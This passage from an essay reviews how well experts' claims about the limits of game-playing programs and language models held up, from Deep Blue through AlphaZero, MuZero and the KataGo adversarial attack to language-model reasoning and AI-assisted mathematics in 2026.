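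The people who said Deep Blue would lead nowhere were right about its method. IoT World Today's *25 Years Ago Today* quotes an interview in which Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's creators, said 25 years later that the gains in AI since 1997 came mostly from machine learning. Experts' predictions about the wider field were less accurate. McDermott admitted telling his students in 1996 that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. In 1997 he also described neural networks as one more tool "that appears to work some of the time" and expected no big breakthroughs soon.

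### What experts said about AlphaGo

AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, learned from human games and then improved by self-play. In January 2016 the company announced that it had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) quotes the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna as saying that many experts had not expected this for another decade. In the same article, Francesca Rossi of IBM said that the techniques seemed general enough for uses beyond games. In March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

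Michael Littman, a co-author of the 1996 survey that had left TD-Gammon's prospects open, responded in *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* (Scientific American, 2016). The subtitle calls the victory "a relatively narrow achievement", but in the text Littman argued that specialised machines will likely beat people at any task that someone can define precisely, because specialisation improves performance at one task and reduces it at others. A hoe, for example, digs up roots better than a handaxe but is worse at cutting wood. Brown CS Blog's *Michael Littman Comments On Google's AlphaGo Program In TechCrunch* (2016) reports that he said AlphaGo's technology could potentially be applied to self-driving cars.

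Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, was more doubtful about the method. In May 2016 he said that similar AI would be difficult to apply in other situations, and that machine learning was still "99% human work" (Vanian 2016, *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Still A Work In Progress*). People had designed AlphaGo's networks and chosen its training data.

Etzioni expanded on this in an interview that autumn, Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*. He said that AlphaGo had trained on 30 million positions, whereas no student gets to study 30 million old exam papers. He called such programs "narrow savants". His institute had offered $50,000 for software that could pass an eighth-grade science test, and none of the more than 780 teams scored above 60% on the multiple-choice questions. In 2019 the institute's own program, Aristo, scored above 90% on the text-only multiple-choice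 questions of such a test. Aristo relied on language models and owed little to AlphaGo. Etzioni was right that AlphaGo would not lead to a program that could pass the test, but a different method produced one within three years.

### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero repeats a cycle of searching, playing and training. Silver and colleagues write its network as

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

where $s$ is the position and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable values. The output $\mathbf{p}$ holds the move probabilities, and $v$ is the expected result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

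Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations in its *tree search*. Each one starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree of possible continuations, choosing at every step the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the positions the search has reached through this move. $P(s,a)$ is the network's probability for the move, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $N(s)$ is the total for all moves from that position. The factor $c$ sets how much the search favours exploring. A move the network rates at 40% starts with ten times the bonus of a move it rates at 4%, but the bonus shrinks each time the search tries the move. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages along the path. The search then uses each move's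 share of the visits from the current position as its new probability. These new probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, are usually better than the network's original probabilities.

AlphaZero picks moves for both sides according to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ until the game ends with a result $z$, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the *loss*, a measure of the network's errors on the positions from these games:

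$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c'\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player went on to win, the penalty is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The middle term penalises the network for giving low probability to moves that the search rated highly. If the search gave a move 60% and the network gave it only 10%, that move adds 1.38 to the loss, compared with 0.31 if the network had also given it 60%. The last term, with a small constant $c'$, keeps the parameters in $\theta$ from growing too large. Because the network learns to imitate the search, the next search starts from better guesses and produces better moves to imitate.

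To avoid the stalling that Pollack and Blair described, AlphaZero adds random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, which keeps self-play exploring without dice. It also needs far less speed than its rivals. In chess it examined 80,000 positions per second, while its opponent Stockfish examined 70 million.

### What each successor removed

Between 2016 and 2019, DeepMind repeatedly removed some human contribution from its programs and checked whether they still played as well.

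| Program | What DeepMind removed | What it kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Reliance on a hand-written formula for judging positions | Human games, the rules, tree search | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games | The rules, tree search, use of the Go board's symmetry | Beat the version that had defeated Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Use of symmetry, and nearly all tuning for each game | The rules, tree search | Beat a three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40; won 28 and drew 72 against Stockfish; won 90, drew 2 and lost 8 against the shogi champion program Elmo |
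| MuZero (2019) | The rules, within the search | Tree search, the list of legal moves in the current position | Matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a record on 57 Atari games |

The 100–0 result comes from Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). These results complicate Littman's point about specialisation because the methods became more general without becoming weaker, even though each trained player remained a specialist.

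*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) explains how MuZero plans without being given the rules. It uses three learned functions. The first turns recent boards or screens into an internal state, a set of numbers. The second takes an internal state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next internal state. The third predicts move probabilities and a value from any internal state, as AlphaZero's network does from a board. The search looks ahead by applying these functions repeatedly. The internal states need not resemble a board, because training only requires them to give accurate predictions of rewards, values and moves.

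DeepMind trained a separate copy of MuZero for each of 57 Atari games, and the median score was about 20 times the human level. A median can hide failures on a few difficult games. Schrittwieser and colleagues state that the method does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

### The doubts of 2018

MuZero makes it possible to check several doubts researchers had raised about AlphaZero, many of them in Quanta's article. Pedro Domingos, of the University of Washington, was not sure that its ideas would "generalize readily", because games are so unusual. A game has a clear winner, for example, while a self-driving car has to weigh speed against the law and human life. Josh Tenenbaum, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought such programs were very far from real thinking. Chollet warned against overestimating the importance of games, since humans are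 not very good at them.

Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robots at Berkeley, pointed out that all these successes came from settings that computers could simulate perfectly. Simulators don't capture what happens when a robot touches a surface, so a task like screwing on a bottle cap also requires real experience. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, added that a learned model of a complex environment is very different from a perfect one. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, made a similar point in December 2018. He told an interviewer, quoted in Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality*, that board games are easy in some ways because it is so clear how one position leads to the next.

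MuZero's results only partly support Bengio. In Go, its learned model worked as well as the true rules, even when the search ran for 10 seconds per move instead of the 0.1 seconds used in training. In Atari, extra searching helped only slightly and stopped helping after about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attribute this to a less accurate model. Go and Atari games are both far simpler than the real settings that Bengio and Finn had in mind.

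Marcus made the most specific prediction, writing that DeepMind would "likely require" more built-in machinery to cover both Atari and board games than either AlphaZero or the company's earlier Atari program had alone. He noted that the Atari program had less built in than AlphaZero, with neither the rules nor a tree search. He suspected that DeepMind had tried it on Go and not reported the failure, though he offered no evidence. He also thought it unlikely that the company could remove as much human knowledge as it claimed to have removed and still be as successful.

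Less than two years later, MuZero handled both kinds of game with less built-in knowledge of them than AlphaZero had. Marcus could answer that MuZero's functions for learning a model are themselves extra machinery, and that it still needed a tree search. This is a fair defence of his general view that designers have to supply some structure, but not of his prediction about Atari, because he had counted the rules among the things built in.

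His claim was better supported for other kinds of games. In 2018, Quanta described StarCraft II, a war game in which players see only part of the map, as beyond AI's reach. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's top league in 2019, but AlphaZero's method had not been enough on its own. AlphaStar began by imitating human players and then trained against a pool of opponents.

### Beyond board games

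Researchers have often extended AlphaZero's method by turning another problem into a game. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor treated the multiplication of matrices (tables of numbers) as a one-player game whose goal was to use as few multiplications as possible. For 4-by-4 matrices in arithmetic with only 0 and 1, it found a method that needs 47 multiplications, two fewer than the best method known before. AlphaProof, the program that solved Olympiad problems, treats an unfinished proof as a position and each step of reasoning as a move. Rossi was therefore right that the techniques would extend beyond games.

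Finn's observation helps explain which problems programs were able to solve. A computer can check every multiplication and every step of a formal proof, so the program has a perfect simulator and a clear goal. The sceptics of 2018 underestimated how many valuable problems have these properties.

DeepMind's enthusiasts also made mistakes. Quanta reported that the company expected its game-playing techniques might soon help with protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. DeepMind did make a breakthrough on this problem with AlphaFold, but with a different method from the one it had forecast. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had already determined, without playing any kind of game.

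DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, also uses a learned model but drops the tree search. It learns to predict what will happen next in its environment, then practises on those predictions. With a single set of settings it learned more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and simulated robot control. It was also the first program to learn without human examples to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task that requires a long series of steps such as making tools. But it still trained from scratch on each task, so although the method is general, the players it produces are narrow.

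A single system that plays many games is a bigger step. In February 2018, DeepMind's IMPALA learned 57 Atari games and 30 three-dimensional levels, and practice at one game seemed to improve its play at others, according to Quanta Magazine. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, from November 2025, uses a language model to follow instructions in commercial video games, including some it never trained on. In December 2025, researchers at NVIDIA and several universities released NitroGen, which learned from 40,000 hours of video showing people playing more than 1,000 games. With further training on an unfamiliar game, it completed up to 52% more tasks than a model trained from scratch.

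These agents do transfer what they have learned, but they mostly gained this ability by imitating people or by starting from a language model. DeepMind worked from 2016 to 2019 to remove human examples from training, but the agents that generalise best across games use them again.

AlphaZero's trained Go player can play only Go. Its inputs describe a Go board and its outputs are Go moves, so it cannot take a chess position as input. Of the limitations Marcus suspected in such players, only the one about board size proved easy to fix. KataGo, a strong open-source program based on the same method, learned to play on many board sizes with one network.

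### The hole in superhuman Go

In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat KataGo, a leading Go program, in 14 games out of 15. Marcus recounts the research behind the win in *David beats Go-liath*. Adam Gleave, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and colleagues including the computer scientist Stuart Russell had constructed a position by hand that KataGo badly misjudged. They then trained a second program to find ways to exploit such mistakes. That program played poorly against strong humans but beat KataGo consistently. Pelrine, a co-author of the research, learned his strategy from it.

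The attacker lets KataGo form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then slowly surrounds the ring while drawing KataGo's moves to other parts of the board. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. An experienced human player would usually notice the danger.

Pollack and Blair had warned of this kind of weakness in 1996, writing that a program that learns by self-play might explore only a narrow range of strategies and remain vulnerable to other programs or human experts. Nothing in self-play led either copy of KataGo to try the ring strategy, so neither had to learn to defend against it. Marcus wrote in 2023 that he had always wondered how well AlphaGo would cope with strange styles of play. His 2018 paper raised related doubts, such as whether AlphaGo could play to lose, but did not predict this weakness.

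In 2024 Tom Tseng, Gleave, Pelrine and colleagues tested three defences against the attack. They trained KataGo on hand-made examples of it, put KataGo through repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and replaced its network with one of a different design. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every version, usually with another variation on the ring. Programs that are superhuman against ordinary opponents can therefore still lose to an opponent who is looking for their mistakes.

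### The claims by scope

| Claim | Scope | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue can do nothing but play chess (McDermott, 1997) | System | Held |
| AlphaGo is a "narrow savant" (Etzioni, 2016) | System | Held |
| AlphaZero's trained players cannot transfer skill between games (Marcus, 2018) | System | Held |
| TD-Gammon's approach works only in backgammon (a belief that Mnih and colleagues report) | Method | Failed by 2013 |
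| Self-play can leave a program vulnerable to unfamiliar strategies (Pollack and Blair, 1996) | Method | Held |
| Deep Blue has no bearing on the future of AI (commentators whom McDermott cites, 1997) | Method, on the fairest reading | Held |
| AlphaGo's techniques will apply outside games (Rossi, 2016) | Method | Held |
| AlphaZero's ideas may not generalise readily (Domingos, 2018) | Method | Held for problems without a simulator or clear goal, failed for mathematics |
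| Covering Atari and board games together will likely take more built-in machinery (Marcus, 2018) | Method | Mostly failed in 2019 |
| Computers need many more years to challenge the best chess players (McDermott, 1996) | Field | Failed in 1997 |
| Programs will not master Go for about a decade (many experts, before 2016) | Field | Failed in 2016 |
| No computer will be as smart as people within ten years (AI researchers whom Etzioni polled, 2016) | Field | Period just ended; depends on the definition |

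Claims about what a particular program could not do all held, but they were easy to get right, because someone who knows how a finished program works can usually see its limits. Claims about whether a method would generalize did best when the speaker could identify the source of the program's strength and say whether it could be used for other problems. Deep Blue's strength came from chips and features designed for chess, which clearly could not be. AlphaZero's came from a training cycle that works wherever a program can try actions and score the results, but most of its critics paid more attention to the games than to the training.

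The two claims from the field with clear outcomes failed quickly, but both predicted when a program would master a game, not whether it would become general. Etzioni polled fellows of the field's main professional society about general intelligence. None of those who answered expected a computer as smart as people "in the broad sense" within ten years, and a quarter answered "never".

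## Claims about language models, 2018 to 2026

Unlike a Go program, a language model can process text on any subject. But predicting the next word still looks like one narrow task, and many experts expected language models to remain good at that and little else.

### How one narrow task came to cover many

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word. Training adjusts the network's values $\theta$ to reduce the average loss

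$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is token number $t$ in a training text of $T$ tokens. Suppose the text is "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent Greek." If the model gave "Greek" a probability of 5%, that word adds about 3.0 to the sum. If it gave 50%, the word adds only 0.7. Grammar is enough to tell the model that the name of a language comes next, but to do better it has to connect Athens with Greek. Nobody marked the sentence as a geography question, yet the model lowers its loss by learning the answer.

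Text from the web is full of such unmarked tasks. Sums come before their answers, reviews before their star ratings, and long posts before a summary that starts with "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). In 2019, to test whether a model would pick up these tasks, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2 on text from 8 million web pages and then tried it on tasks it had no special training for. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" after an article. They had filtered out pages in other languages, but GPT-2 could still translate a little French, because English pages sometimes quote a French phrase and explain it. The same model could attempt all of the tasks, though it did much worse than specialised systems on most of them.

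A specialised translation program models the probability of an output given an input. Radford and colleagues wanted their model to take into account the task as well, described in ordinary words. The user therefore selects the task through the *prompt*, the text they give the model.

Examples in the prompt can make a language model's answers more accurate. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, has over 100 times as many adjustable values as GPT-2. Tom Brown and colleagues asked it to add three-digit numbers. It got 34% right when the prompt contained only the question, 66% after one worked example and 80% after a longer list of them. The network did not change between these tests. The examples helped because a list of correct sums is more likely to continue with another correct sum. The skill was real but uneven, and GPT-3 got fewer than 10% of five-digit sums right even with examples.

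### What the builders added later

GPT-2 and GPT-3 were pure text predictors. If asked a question, they might respond with more questions, because in texts such as exam papers one question follows another. OpenAI addressed this in 2022 with InstructGPT. People wrote good answers for the model to imitate and ranked several of its answers to the same prompt. A second network learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning then made answers with a high predicted ranking more likely. Testers preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger.

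Another improvement came from letting models write out their reasoning. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If the next token has to be the final answer to a five-step problem, the model must do all five steps at once. If it writes the steps down, each result becomes part of the input for the next step. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google prompted the company's PaLM model with worked solutions so that it would write out its own steps. This raised its score on a set of school maths problems from 18% to 57%.

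OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, explains that DeepSeek trained R1 by giving its existing model many hard problems and rewarding it for right answers. One version, which was given no human examples of reasoning at this stage, improved from 16% to 71% on a US mathematics contest. Carlini sees little fundamental difference between this method and the way AlphaZero learned Go.

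Developers also gave models *tools*. The model writes a request, such as a web search or a short program, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text. In mathematics, the most important tool is Lean, a language for writing proofs, with a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules.

These additions matter for judging claims about limits, because a critic who said that text prediction would never do something can fairly ask whether text prediction or the additions eventually made it possible.

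### Marcus's trophies and cookies

In January 2020, Marcus published some simple tests of GPT-2 in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, an article in The Gradient. He typed the beginning of a sentence and let the model finish it. When he described two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. For four plates with one cookie each, it gave 24 cookies. It correctly continued "I grew up in Athens" with fluent Greek, but it gave fluent English for someone from Hamburg and fluent Creole for someone from Mykonos. When he asked three times which language a man from Delphi most likely spoke, it answered Greek, Latin and "Coptic Arabic".

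Marcus concluded that GPT-2 had "no idea what it is talking about". He rejected the defense that it had never seen any images, arguing that people understand stories from text alone all the time. He considered this a failure of the method as well, because "prediction does not equal understanding", and recommended investing in different approaches. But he wrote only that learning from data with almost nothing built in had failed "so far".

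GPT-3 came out four months later, and people who retried Marcus's questions found that it handled them well. It probably hadn't memorised the answers, because its web data ended in 2019. GPT-3 used the same method as GPT-2, with a larger network and more text. It had no instruction training, long reasoning or tools.

Marcus and Davis (2020) responded that August in *GPT-3, Bloviator* with harder questions about everyday situations. In one, you pour a little grape juice into your cranberry juice. You are thirsty and can't smell anything because of a cold, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." It also suggested sawing a narrow door in half to get a table through.

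By 2022 newer versions of GPT-3 could answer most of these questions too. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander described the pattern: a critic shows that a model fails at some easy tasks and says that they require real intelligence, a larger model of the same kind passes, and critics find slightly harder tasks. In a reply quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling*, Marcus accepted that correct answers had become more likely from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He denied that this had fixed the underlying problem, which he took to be that the models lack an internal model of the world.

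The psychologist Steven Pinker agreed with Marcus in a debate on the same question. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more examples …*, Pinker (2022) doubted that each new model would avoid its predecessor's blunders, and added that even if it did, this would not show that the models were approaching general intelligence. He also wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write an article or a legal brief, which he attributed to the program's lack of intentions. Within a year people were using ChatGPT for all three. Pinker was wrong about whether people would use such a model, but there was some basis for doubting that they should. In 2023 a New York court fined two lawyers over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

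### Foundations, a moving table and toy blocks

In August 2021 more than 100 researchers, most of them at Stanford, proposed the term *foundation model* for a model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. At the workshop that launched the term, the Berkeley computer scientist Jitendra Malik called these models "castles in the air" with "no foundation whatsoever". He accepted that language models were useful, but said their language had no connection to the physical world and they had no real understanding. He pointed out that language evolved after perception and movement. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had published a related theoretical argument in 2020.

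Malik's complaint about real understanding is too vague to score, but whether these models serve as foundations in practice can be scored. They do, even for some systems that act in a visual world, such as SIMA 2, an agent that plays unfamiliar video games. Malik had already conceded that the models were useful, so this counts only against the strongest reading of his claim.

In a podcast interview in January 2022, Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, gave the example of an object that moves with a table when you push the table. He believed that no text in the world explains this, and said that a machine that learned only from text was "never gonna learn about this", even if it was "GPT-5000". He specified an ability, a method and a horizon, so his claim is unusually easy to check. When OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, it could answer what happens to the object. It had learned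 from text and code, without images, and its instruction training was not about physics.

A model doesn't need a text that explains LeCun's exact example, though he may have been right that none existed. Many texts describe cups on trays, luggage on carts and dinners on trains, and a model that predicts them well has to represent what usually happens to objects resting on other objects. Bar-Hillel had made a similar mistake about translation. LeCun has continued to argue that language models have only a superficial grasp of the physical world.

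Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and his colleagues tested whether language models could plan. They used Blocksworld, a planning problem descended from the same kind of micro-world as SHRDLU's table. The model gets an arrangement of blocks and a goal, and must list moves that lead from one to the other. In 2023 GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems. The researchers then changed the wording but kept the logic the same, for example by calling the action of picking up a block "attack". GPT-4 solved only a few percent of these versions, which suggests that it had relied on familiar wording. In 2024 the researchers wrote that language models that generate text one token at a time cannot plan "by themselves", and recommended combining them with separate programs that check their plans.

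That September the same group tested a preview of o1. It solved 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the disguised ones, but only 24% of a harder set that required at least 20 moves. A conventional planning program solved all of them quickly. Kambhampati and his colleagues acknowledged the large improvement, but classed o1 as a "large reasoning model", a different kind of system from those their claim was about. In 2025 Augusto Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning tasks as a strong conventional planner, though it did worse when they disguised the words.

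### Apple's collapsing puzzles

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested several reasoning models, including R1, on puzzles whose difficulty could be increased step by step. In one of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and can never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The models did well with a few discs, but their accuracy fell to zero at around ten. Giving them the solution method didn't help. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the difficulty at which they failed, although they had room for more.

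Some of this has a simple explanation. The shortest solution for $n$ discs takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so a model that makes each move correctly with probability $p$ finishes without a mistake with probability

$$p^{\,2^n-1}$$

If a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right with independent probability $p = 0.999$, its chance of completing the shortest solution without a mistake is 77% for 8 discs, 36% for 10 and less than 2% for 12. Its accuracy can therefore fall sharply as discs are added, even if it hasn't reached a new limit on its reasoning. A person writing out the 4,095 moves for 12 discs would probably make a mistake too.

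Alex Lawsen raised other objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that was partly a joke and listed the language model Claude as a co-author. With 15 discs, the list of 32,767 moves would not have fitted within the models' maximum output. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet Apple counted the models' answers to them as failures. When Lawsen asked for a program that would solve the 15-disc puzzle, instead of a list of moves, the models wrote one.

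These objections do not explain all the results. A solution for ten discs fits within the limit, and a constant error rate would not make a model write less as a puzzle gets harder. One model made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong within the first few moves of a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Its failures evidently depended on more than the length of the solution, perhaps on how often each puzzle appears on the web.

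In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a small language model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They gave the model the strategy, asked it for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among several answers. This shows that a system made of language models can carry out a very long procedure reliably, but not that a single model can do so by itself, which was closer to what Apple had tested.

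| Claim | Scope | First pass | What had changed | The critic's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 can't follow a simple sequence of events (Marcus, January 2020) | System, with a doubt about the method | GPT-3, 2020 | Size and data | Accepts that answers improved, but not that the underlying problem is solved |
| GPT-3 can't reason about everyday situations (Marcus and Davis, August 2020) | System | Most questions by 2022 | Mainly further training, including on instructions | The same |
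| Foundation models have no foundation (Malik, August 2021) | Method | Can't be scored | – | Accepted from the start that they were useful |
| A model trained on text will never learn that an object moves with its table (LeCun, January 2022) | Method, "never" | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Size, data and instruction training | Still considers the models' grasp of the physical world superficial |
| Language models can't plan by themselves (Kambhampati and colleagues, 2022 to 2024) | Method | o1, September 2024, on short problems | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | Accepts the gain, but calls o1 a different kind of system |
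| Reasoning models collapse on long puzzles (Apple, June 2025) | Systems tested | Programs, June 2025; 20 discs, November 2025 | Writing code; many calls with voting | Had tested only the models of the time |

### Carlini's change of mind

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher in computer security and machine learning, is one of the few experts to have written in detail about being wrong. He reviewed his talks from about 2018 to 2021 and found that he had treated language models as "fun toys". He thought they might help with single tasks such as translation, but would never be general-purpose technologies. GPT-2 and GPT-3 didn't change his mind, and neither did PaLM in 2022. PaLM could explain jokes, but he asked to hear about it once it did something useful.

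His reasons were the usual ones. He thought a model that predicted the next token could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. He was also fairly certain that it would not build an internal model of the world and so would remain a simple statistical predictor. He committed himself to these limits around 2021, so he could later tell that the models had passed them. By March 2025 he was relying on language models in his own work and wrote, "I was wrong. I have changed my mind."

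Carlini was about to join Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he had an interest in their success, but he was uncertain how far language models would improve. He thought they might outperform human experts at most intellectual work within three to five years, or might improve only in ordinary ways. He still believed that something fundamental would eventually stop their rapid growth, though he admitted he had no idea what.

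Carlini compared the usual sceptical argument, which again invokes the first-step fallacy, to saying that nobody can reach the moon by building taller towers. He agreed that the objection works for towers, because physical laws explain why they fail, but argued that no comparable law determines where language models must stop. His example of early overconfidence was the *Life* magazine quotation that Minsky denied. He asked sceptics to name in advance a line that would change their minds if a model crossed it. He suggested four, and thought that models had already partly crossed three.

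The claim about small amounts of data was that a language model could never learn a new board game from its rules or a new programming language from its manual. Carlini noted that OpenAI's o3 had solved puzzles in the ARC test from fewer than four examples each, at great expense. Google had reported a result closer to these examples in 2024. Its Gemini 1.5 model was given a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and translated into it about as well as a person who had studied the same material. The claim therefore failed, although models still need far more text than a person does before they can learn in this way, and many keep nothing from the material once it is no longer in the prompt.

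The claim that a model's output can't be more intelligent than its training data also failed. Carlini cited research in which a model learned chess only from the games of weak players and then played better than any of them. To see how this can happen, suppose that in some position 40% of weak players find the best move and the rest split evenly among six bad ones. A model that predicts these players well gives the best move a probability of 40% and each bad move 10%, so if it always plays the most likely move, it plays the best one. Picking the most likely move fails when most players make the same mistake. Reinforcement learning doesn't have that limitation, because it rewards correct answers whether or not anyone in the training data had found them.

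The claim about computational depth is that models can't solve problems that need more than a fixed number of steps. Carlini pointed out that this is true only for a single token, since a model can take more steps by writing out its reasoning. The amount of text a model can handle at once is still finite, as is every computer's memory, but he considered this limit irrelevant in practice.

The remaining claim is that language models can't generate new knowledge. Carlini thought this might be the last barrier, and the only one on his list that models might not cross. He also found it hard to state precisely, because "new" usually means applying old ideas to different problems.

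### New mathematics

Mathematics is a good test of whether a model can produce new knowledge, because an open problem has no known solution to copy and a computer can check the answer. The Jacobian conjecture is a famous example, and its solution is short enough to explain here.

The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which compute new coordinates for a point from its old ones using only addition and multiplication. The *Jacobian determinant* of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks a tiny volume around a point, and is negative if the map also mirrors the volume. If another polynomial map can undo the first one, the determinant must be the same non-zero number everywhere. The conjecture is that, conversely, any polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere can be undone by another polynomial map. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture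 is false thanx’* traces the two-dimensional version to 1884 and the general one to 1939, and reports that several well-known mathematicians offered proofs that contained errors.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample that he had found with the company's Claude Fable 5:

$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}$$

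*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) used a proof checker to confirm that the determinant is −2 everywhere. The map therefore doubles and mirrors every tiny volume, without flattening any. This is easy to see very close to the origin, where $F$ is almost the same as $(z, y, 2x)$, which swaps two directions and doubles one.

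But $F$ sends the three points $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$, $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ to the same point, $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. At the second point, for example, $xy = -\tfrac32$, so $1+xy$ and $4+3xy$ are both $-\tfrac12$. The first new coordinate is then $-\tfrac{13}{16} + \tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac14$, and the other two are zero. A map that undid $F$ would have to send $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$ to all three points, which no map can do. So the conjecture is false in three dimensions, and adding coordinates that $F$ leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional version is still open.

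In October OpenAI released 372 results from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and 27% solved special cases. OpenAI later withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. It had given the model about 4,000 open problems, so the model fully solved roughly 6% of them. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, some by AI alone and others by people with heavy AI assistance. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. In November Alpöge and Claude proved one of the 32, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed.

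In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls being asked at dinner the evening before whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more. The ironic title refers to "stochastic parrots", a 2021 phrase describing language models as merely stitching words together.

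A defender of the line about new knowledge could say that people supplied the important ideas. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months, and concludes that current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge himself says that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). The objection doesn't cover OpenAI's release, for which the company says a single agent produced almost all of the 372 results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

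Another possible objection, that the models only recombine what mathematicians already know and so produce no new knowledge, would also rule out much of what human mathematicians publish, which reuses known ideas in unexpected places. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his own in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and he called the solutions deeply creative. He also repeated the common wisdom that mathematicians have only a few tricks and apply them again and again.

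De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to give people insight. The Riemann proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code, and mathematicians do not yet know why the theorem is true. This is a good reason to want a better proof, but before November nobody knew the theorem was true. Most of the objection does not apply to the Jacobian counterexample, because a student can check it by hand.

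The claim that language models can't produce new knowledge is false, but they still usually fail at hard open problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none.

### Whether the additions concede the point

Critics can still say that these claims concerned pure text prediction. The systems that solved open problems also used instruction training, reinforcement learning on long reasoning, and often a proof checker. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) had called for a hybrid approach with built-in knowledge and reasoning in place of ever larger training sets, and a language model that works with the proof checker Lean is a hybrid of a sort. On this view, developers succeeded by giving up the method the critics had attacked.

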